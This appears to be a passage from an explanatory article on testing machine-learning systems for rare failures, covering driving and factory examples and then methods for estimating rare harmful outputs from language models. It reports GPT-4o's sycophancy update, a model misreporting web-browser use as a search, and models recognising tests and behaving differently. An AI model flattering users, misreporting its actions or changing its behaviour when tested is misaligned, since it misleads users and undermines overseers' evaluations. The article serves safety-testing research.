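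With 100 kinds, the chance that any particular one stays hidden is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. With 100,000 kinds, the developers repair about 1,000 failures, roughly ten times as many as with 100 kinds, but remove only 1% of the risk, so the distance between surprises rises to just 1 million/0.99 ≈ 1.01 million miles. Koopman put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" when describing the real world, so he didn't claim to know which case is closer to the truth.

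The usual reply is that one repair can cover a whole class of situations. A network that learns to detect a pedestrian half hidden by a white van will probably also detect one half hidden by a blue van. The benefit depends on how far repairs generalise. Suppose the 100,000 kinds fall into 500 classes of 200, and fixing any member of a class fixes them all. Each class then appears twice on average during the test, so a given class has a 13.5% chance, e^(−2), of never appearing. Repairs remove 86.5% of the risk, and the vehicle goes 7.4 million miles between surprises. If each repair fixes only half of its class, the vehicle goes about 1.8 million miles.

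Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has built its method on this idea. According to Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026), a program called Meteor finds a failure in recorded driving and proposes an explanation, for example that the model overlooks low obstacles that blend into the road. It then tests the explanation by searching the recordings for similar scenes. If these confirm the weakness, they become training data, and a simulator called Genario adds versions with other weather, light and obstacles. The company says it does not pursue "black swan" events that will essentially never recur. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no failure rates from before and after a repair, so it doesn't show how much of each class of failure a repair removes.

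Developers could tell the two cases apart well before a billion miles, because repeats appear early when there are few kinds of surprise. After 20 surprises, there are 190 pairs that might match. The chance of at least one repeat is 87% if there are 100 equally common kinds, and about 0.2% if there are 100,000.

In practice some kinds of surprise are much more common than others. The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, allows for that. It estimates the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind as the share of logged surprises whose kind has appeared exactly once. If 300 of 1,000 logged surprises are the only ones of their kind, about 30% of future surprises will be of new kinds. Perfectly fixing every kind in the log would then leave about 30% of the risk, or one surprise per 3.3 million miles.

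This requires someone to decide when two surprises are of the same kind. A broad category such as "hidden pedestrian" will produce many repeats, and a narrow one such as "pedestrian behind a white van in rain" very few. The useful test is whether the same repair prevents both surprises. Developers can check this by training the model on some of the failures in a class and testing it on the rest. They can also drive the repaired vehicle. Over the next 10 million miles, it should meet about 10 surprises if repairs don't generalise, and only one or two if each repair fixes its entire class of 200.

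Neither check stays valid forever. New kinds of vehicle appear on the roads, and a supplier may change the glass.

### What development teams report

Published accounts of practice suggest that the kind of edge case worth finding depends on what the product is for. The evidence in them consists of a few measurements and a good deal of practitioners' experience.

Song, Borg and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring ML testing in practice*, reviewed research on testing together with engineers at Axis Communications, who develop software that counts people in places such as shopping malls. The software has to be accurate on average, so missing one person in an unusual hat doesn't matter as long as the hourly figures are right. For a security camera, missing one intruder who crawls under it would be serious. The engineers thought it could be useful, for counting, to look for underrepresented scenarios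 as well as very rare ones, but nobody measured whether doing so improved the counts.

Axis already had a practical way to find underperforming conditions. The team scores each scene (operating environment) separately instead of averaging over one mixed test set. It runs tests of different sizes whenever the code changes, every night and every week. Some test only the algorithms, and others test the actual hardware.

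The research was harder to use. The reviewers started with 180 papers, but only five closely matched the engineers' most important question, how to test a dataset, and none of those five offered a method the engineers could apply directly. Axis works with 100,000 to 10 million images, often in high definition, while many of the papers used images of 32 by 32 pixels. Another Axis team tried surprise adequacy, which measures how far an input's activations lie from those of the training data, but chose a different method, partly because the calculation didn't scale.

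In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (2023), Openja, Khomh and colleagues examined the test code in 11 open-source projects. They found tests for 17 properties, but developers frequently tested only 20% to 30% of those, including correctness, consistency and efficiency. Tests of bias and fairness made up 3.9% in computer vision, and tests of security and privacy 2%. Many tests accepted any result within a set numerical tolerance. Examining the code is more reliable than asking developers what they test, but 11 projects are a small sample from some years ago, and a team may run tests that it doesn't store with its code.

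In the 2025 SE Radio podcast interview *Jacob Visovatti and Conner Goodrum on Testing ML Models for Enterprise Products*, two engineers at Deepgram, a speech-technology company, describe how their team handles bad transcripts reported by customers. The team first finds out whether the fault lies in the request, the audio, the surrounding software or the model. If it is the model, they try to reproduce the failure under many different conditions, then retrain the model, release the new version and wait for more feedback. They also check that a fix for one customer doesn't make results worse for others.

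Some customers can't share recordings for privacy reasons, so Deepgram generates substitutes. A language model writes sentences containing a difficult word or number, a speech program reads them in different voices and accents, and other software adds noise such as traffic or a busy call centre. Visovatti also recommends fuzz testing, which tries hundreds or thousands of random inputs in every test run.

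The engineers warn against relying on one average. A transcript can have 90% or 95% of its words right and still miss all the technical terms, which may be the words the customer cares about most. A more accurate transcript can also break a customer's program written for the old format. They advise listening to the audio before building elaborate tools. Their approach is plausible, but the interview gives no failure rates to show how well it works.

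A published method for safety-critical systems resembles this process but organises the search by type of defect. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, propose four steps:

1. Choose a measure of data quality, such as coverage of weather conditions, and name the kind of defect it might reveal.
2. Measure the test set, and collect more data if it falls short of a target.
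3. Run the model on the new data, and keep cases that lower its score.
4. Repeat with another measure to look for other defects.

Sahu and Carlan tried this on a model that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of signs in the original test set and 32.6% after software had added snow. This shows only that the model missed more signs in artificial snow. They collected no photographs of real snow, and they leave open whether generated data can replace collected data.

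The rule in step 3 also needs care, because an unreadable picture lowers the score as reliably as a difficult one. In another test, the model missed 98.33% of the signs after the images were altered to produce missing patterns of activity inside the network. Someone would have to check that those images are still readable before counting the misses as defects.

Their second example, a model that marks railway tracks in images, shows how a coverage figure can mislead. The test images contained 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%, but the weather labels didn't include fog, so the figure couldn't show that fog was missing. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the model's score for overlap with the true regions fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

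### Collecting what the dataset lacks

Most of what a camera records in use is ordinary, so storing everything wastes space, but storing only a small random sample loses the rare inputs. In *From Big Data to Fast Data*, Reis, Henle and colleagues (2026) propose having the vehicle select which data to keep as it drives. Many existing systems keep whatever looks unusual compared with a fixed set of old data, so they may keep recording the same unusual thing long after the developers have enough examples.

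In the proposed closed loop, the vehicle keeps a running summary of the data collected so far and compares it with a target. It scores each new input by how much it would close the gap, stores the input if the score is high enough, and updates the summary. In the bottle factory, the target might be 200 photographs of bottles that are both wet and strongly tilted. The camera would store every such photograph while it had only three, and stop storing them once it had 200.

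The paper presents a concept and its requirements, and leaves testing in real driving to future work. The method also requires someone to write down the target, so it has the same weakness as the railway example. If the summary doesn't include fog, the vehicle won't specifically select foggy images to keep.

Data chosen this way has a larger share of rare conditions than normal production, so the factory should also store a small random sample of all bottles to estimate the failure rate.

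### From a failure in use to the test suite

Suppose the bottle factory opens its loading doors in winter, cold bottles mist over, and the camera rejects many intact ones. The test suite is the set of tests that every new version of the model must pass. The team can add a failure like this to it as follows.

The tester saves the photographs with the conditions, the model's predictions and the model's version. An inspector confirms that the bottles are intact. The tester then reproduces the failure by chilling other bottles, and changes one condition at a time to check whether mist is the cause. She photographs 60 misted bottles, including some with real cracks, because a model trained only on intact ones might learn to classify any misted bottle as intact. She puts the photographs of 40 bottles in the training data and those of the other 20 in the test suite, so that no bottle appears in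 both. After retraining, she runs the whole suite to see whether the model now handles mist and whether it has become worse at anything else.

Teams hear about some failures in use more often than others, because some are easier to notice. An inspector who looks through the rejected bottles will find the false alarms. A missed crack goes out with the good bottles, and the factory may hear of it only if a customer complains. If the team adds only reported failures to the test suite, it will contain many false alarms and few missed cracks, although missed cracks are worse. Checking a random sample of the accepted bottles by hand corrects this, but most of the bottles checked will be good.

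A test suite that developers use for repairs gradually stops being an independent measure of the model. The most obvious reason is that its failures end up in the training data. Suppose the camera fails on 20 of 200 test cases, and the developers train it on those 20 until it gets them right. The camera now passes all 200, whether it has learned to handle similar bottles or has memorised 20 photographs and still fails on 10% of new ones.

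Keeping the test cases out of training doesn't fully solve this, because developers also use the results to choose between versions. Suppose they train 20 versions that all have a true failure rate of 10%, test each on 100 cases and keep the best. If the versions' errors are independent, the winner will fail only about five cases on average, so its failure rate will appear to be half the true one. Real versions tend to fail on many of the same cases, so the effect is usually smaller. The strong agreement between the original and rebuilt ImageNet tests in Taori and colleagues' study suggests that a shared test can still rank models well after years of being used to choose them, though training on its failures is a more direct threat.

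An old suite is still worth running. If a new version fails on four of 500 past failures that the previous version handled, the developers know something has gone wrong. But if it passes all 500, they can't use the rule of three to claim a failure rate below 0.6%, because the cases are not a random sample of what the camera will see and the developers changed the model until it passed them.

To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs new photographs drawn at random from current production and labelled by inspectors who haven't seen the camera's results. She scores the finished model on them once, before anyone has used them to repair it or choose a version. Afterwards, she can add the failures to the training data or the test suite, and the next release needs a new sample. She can check a single repair, such as the one for mist, with a much smaller set of newly chilled bottles.

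## Do these methods work for language models?

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has none of the advantages that make the invented bottle camera easy to test. The camera's inputs vary along four measurable factors, the production line changes slowly, the camera's model always gives the same answer for the same photograph, and every bottle is either cracked or intact.

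Suppose the factory also runs a chatbot for its customers. A tester can set the light to 750 lux, halfway between 300 and 1,200, but can't write a sentence halfway between a question about delivery dates and a complaint about broken glass. The input profile also depends on how the model is used, since the same model might answer the factory's customers, write software for another company and help a student with homework.

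A language model also produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. The same question can therefore get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the most probable token. Differently worded answers can also be equally right, such as "Your order ships on Friday" and "We will send it on Friday", so the test oracle can't just compare the answer with a stored one. Testers often use a second language model as a judge instead.

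### Factors, profiles and prompts written by a model

The tester can still describe prompts, the texts people send to the model, by factors. If she chooses six topics, five languages, four tones and three lengths, there are 360 combinations, but a covering array needs only 30 prompts to include every pair of levels.

Unlike light and blur, these factors don't determine most of the input. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model reword each of 309 harmful questions 25 times without changing its meaning. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, would give a harmful answer about once in a million tries. For the worst rewording, the probability was 19%. That is the highest of 25, so most rewordings changed the probability less, but a tester still needs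 several wordings for each combination of factors.

Real conversations can supply the profile. The tester turns each one into a feature vector, sorts the vectors into clusters and uses each cluster's share of the conversations as its weight. Suppose that 50% of the factory's conversations are about orders and 45% about delivery, with failure rates of 0.2% and 0.1%. The other 5% are about injuries from broken glass, where the chatbot fails 4% of the time. The overall rate is

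0.50 × 0.2% + 0.45 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 4% = 0.345%,

and more than half of the failures come from the smallest cluster. Outside testers seldom have such records. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, says that AI companies usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers.

Another model can write the prompts when there are no records. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write questions meant to obtain instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. To study more ordinary use, they had it write 100,000 system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a chatbot) for assistants with different personalities in fields such as sales and medicine. This is an easy way to get many prompts, but the results apply to what one model tends to write, which may be tidier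 and more uniform than real customers' questions.

### New prompts or repeated runs

With a budget of 1,000 answers, the tester can send 1,000 prompts once each or 100 prompts ten times each. Let p be the failure probability of a single prompt. If she runs m randomly chosen prompts k times each, the variance of the estimated average failure rate is

Var(p)/m + E[p(1 − p)]/(mk).

The Var(p)/m term comes from differences between prompts, and the rest of the variance comes from differences between runs of the same prompt. Repeating runs does not reduce the Var(p)/m term.

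Suppose two chatbots each give a bad answer 1% of the time. Chatbot A fails on 1% of runs whatever the prompt. Chatbot B always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the others. With 1,000 different prompts, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is about 0.3 percentage points for both. With 100 prompts run ten times each, the standard error is still 0.3 points for A but 1 point for B, and there is a 37% chance that the test contains none of the prompts on which B fails. So new prompts are better than repeated runs for estimating the average failure rate. Repeated runs show whether a chatbot fails like A or like B, which matters to a customer who asks again after a bad answer.

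Some failures also appear only when a prompt is run repeatedly. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful questions to five small models trained to refuse them, once at temperature zero and then 10,000 times with ordinary random sampling.

| Model | Questions with a harmful answer in one run | Questions with at least one in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
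| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge model decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of the questions would have at least one false alarm over 10,000 runs. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge raised fewer false alarms on Olmo's answers, at most about one in 50,000 if they were spread evenly over the questions. Answers from the other models may have been harder to judge.

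### Probabilities too small to sample

Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to each query. Like the bottle camera's one-in-a-million failure, this behaviour would escape a test of 10,000 about 99% of the time, but in 100 million queries the expected number of harmful answers is

100,000,000 × 0.000001 = 100.

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so it would receive more than 100 million queries a week even if each user sent only one. If a model gives 10,000 harmless answers in a row, the rule of three shows only that its failure rate is probably below about 3 in 10,000. That rate would allow 30,000 harmful answers in 100 million.

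Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of runs needed. They add a fixed vector to the model's activations that makes it more likely to answer harmfully, sample from this altered model, and correct the estimate with importance weights. Their estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary runs, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

That comparison can't confirm the smallest estimates, though. For one question, the method estimated a probability of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, far too small to check with 10,000 ordinary runs. The method also needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a factory that rents a commercial chatbot doesn't have.

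These estimates are for one prompt at a time, with random answers. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) instead use random prompts and set the temperature to zero. They draw the tokens of each prompt independently from one of eight distributions, such as English words or pieces of Python code, and estimate how often the model's next token will be a particular one.

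"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests four estimators on three very small models, with one, two and four layers. The reference probabilities come from running about 4.3 billion random prompts per distribution, and the test uses tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimator could use only 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once. The reference values are rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token appears only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

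Two of the estimators use importance sampling. Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling draws prompts from an exponentially tilted distribution, which favours prompts where the model gives the target token a high score. It replaces one token of the prompt at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that together raise that score. Independent token gradient importance sampling is simpler and tilts each position separately.

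The other two estimators extrapolate from the model's activations without finding a prompt that produces the token. Quadratic logit decomposition splits each prompt's activations into two parts, a and b, then combines every a with every b. Suppose the token appears only when both parts are unusual, each with a probability of one in 10,000. Among 65,536 prompts, about 6.6 have an unusual a and 6.6 an unusual b, but probably none has both. Among the 4.3 billion combinations, about 43 have both, which gives the correct estimate of one in 100 million if the two parts are independent. Gaussian logit difference, the simplest estimator, fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

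Both importance sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, and Gaussian logit difference barely improved on always guessing the same number. The method that changes one token at a time did best on the larger models. Importance sampling still fails if it never finds a prompt that produces the token, the same problem that made the bottle camera's logo failure hard to find. This is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation. They also note that their single-token outputs are unrealistic, because a developer could filter out a dangerous token.

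Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. With a true probability p and an estimate q, the penalty was

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, one ten times too high receives 1.4, and an estimate of zero receives an infinite penalty. Wu and Hilton therefore adjusted each method's estimates before scoring them, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a tester doesn't know the true probabilities and so can't fit this curve.

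Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite at zero and lets the tester choose how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. They also apply multilevel splitting to the activations. When the two kinds of error were penalized about equally, splitting beat quadratic logit decomposition on the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, quadratic logit decomposition could do better because it tends to overestimate. A tester looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it for that reason.

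*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies splitting to commercial models whose activations the researchers can't see. Their program, RareTrap, draws a short list of normally distributed numbers, which can change in small steps even though text can't, and converts it into a string of tokens with the help of a separate open model. With as few as 200 queries, RareTrap estimated the probability of extremely long answers from ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But its prompts don't have to resemble what customers type, and the estimates varied considerably with how it built the prompts. Eshra and colleagues intend the estimates for comparing models and say they don't measure how often a behaviour will occur in use.

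### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

Jones and colleagues forecast what will happen with many more prompts than the tester has tried. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour in one run, and study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of prompts grows. They first convert each probability p into a score:

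ψ = −ln(−ln p).

Extreme-value theory suggests that, for many distributions, the score exceeded by one prompt in n rises linearly with the logarithm of n. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. A straight line in ψ means that it shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is therefore 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, although no prompt in the test came close to that. The forecast is sensitive to the few prompts with the highest probabilities. If the second threshold had been 1 in 30,000 instead of 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴), the forecast would be about 0.3%.

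Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both before and after their final training. The table shows the average errors, in powers of ten, for questions about dangerous substances, where 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten. The comparison method fits a normal distribution to the scores of all the prompts instead of using only the top ten.

| Forecast | Error of the top-ten method | Error of the comparison method |
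|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (from 1,000 prompts) | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by far more. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the comparison method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they give developers a false sense of security.

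Most of these results are for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues ran each prompt at least 100 times on Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted the answers containing a keyword. The average error for the highest probability was 0.17 powers of ten. No experiment extended a forecast by more than a factor of 1,000. All of them assumed that the later prompts came from the same source as the test prompts, but people who want dangerous information are likely to change their questions when the first ones fail.

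Angell and colleagues estimated the risk of any harmful answer, rather than of the fixed sentence. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded questions to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. However, they appear to have split the rewordings at random, which would put versions of the same question in both groups. That would make prediction easier than it is for new questions, as happens when X-rays of the same patient are in both groups.

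### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Tests can miss common behaviours as well as rare ones. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, too agreeable. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had generally done well in offline evaluations, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts to check things like mathematics, coding and personality. The company had also given the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of users of the old version. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style.

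None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time and were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The company gave the favourable figures more weight than the testers' impressions.

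A larger user comparison would probably have strengthened the mistaken case for releasing the GPT-4o update. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, and the comparison also measured approval, so the test shared a flaw with the training. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

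OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including the new signal and better use of the chatbot's memory, had each looked beneficial alone but may have caused the problem together. If so, the problem came from an interaction between changes, which testing one change at a time misses.

By Sunday 27 April, the company could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

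OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to block releases over problems such as deception, hallucination and personality, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user comparisons look good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its offline evaluations and user comparisons, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates and their known limitations. The account is unusually frank about the decision, but it includes no test scores or figure for how often the model was too agreeable.

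### Forecasts checked after release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) directly compares forecasts of a model's misbehaviour with its behaviour in use. To make the forecasts, the researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove its last answer and have the new model write a replacement. Another model then counts the answers that show any of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers count such answers in real conversations in the same way.

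The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, GPT-5 through GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, although they had updated the method after that model's release. They made the forecasts for earlier models retrospectively.

The usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some of that correlation would appear in any forecast that gave common kinds of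 misbehaviour higher rates than rare ones.

On average, the simulation was no more accurate than simply forecasting that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 for 11 kinds, and the simulation was more accurate for 8 of these, compared with 3 of the 9 kinds whose rate changed less. Large changes matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before release which rates will change.

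The worst GPT-5.4 forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

To find the cause of these errors, Williams and colleagues reran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release, which should have reproduced the real rates. The largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The simulated car had a similar problem, because its depth sensor was too clean. The company expects better engineering to fix much of this problem in its own simulations.

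Unlike the bottle camera, a language model may recognise a test and behave differently. Using real conversations also reduces this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour, it labelled at least 98.9% of the records from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

Outside testers can get part of the benefit from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 63.9% of cases, the forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

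The simulation can find a new kind of misbehaviour only if a person or an automated search looks for it. The team's automated search would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 introduced it, but that is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the four releases don't include the GPT-4o update. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A behaviour at that limit would occur about 500 times in 100 million messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the oversampling, but they leave that to future work.
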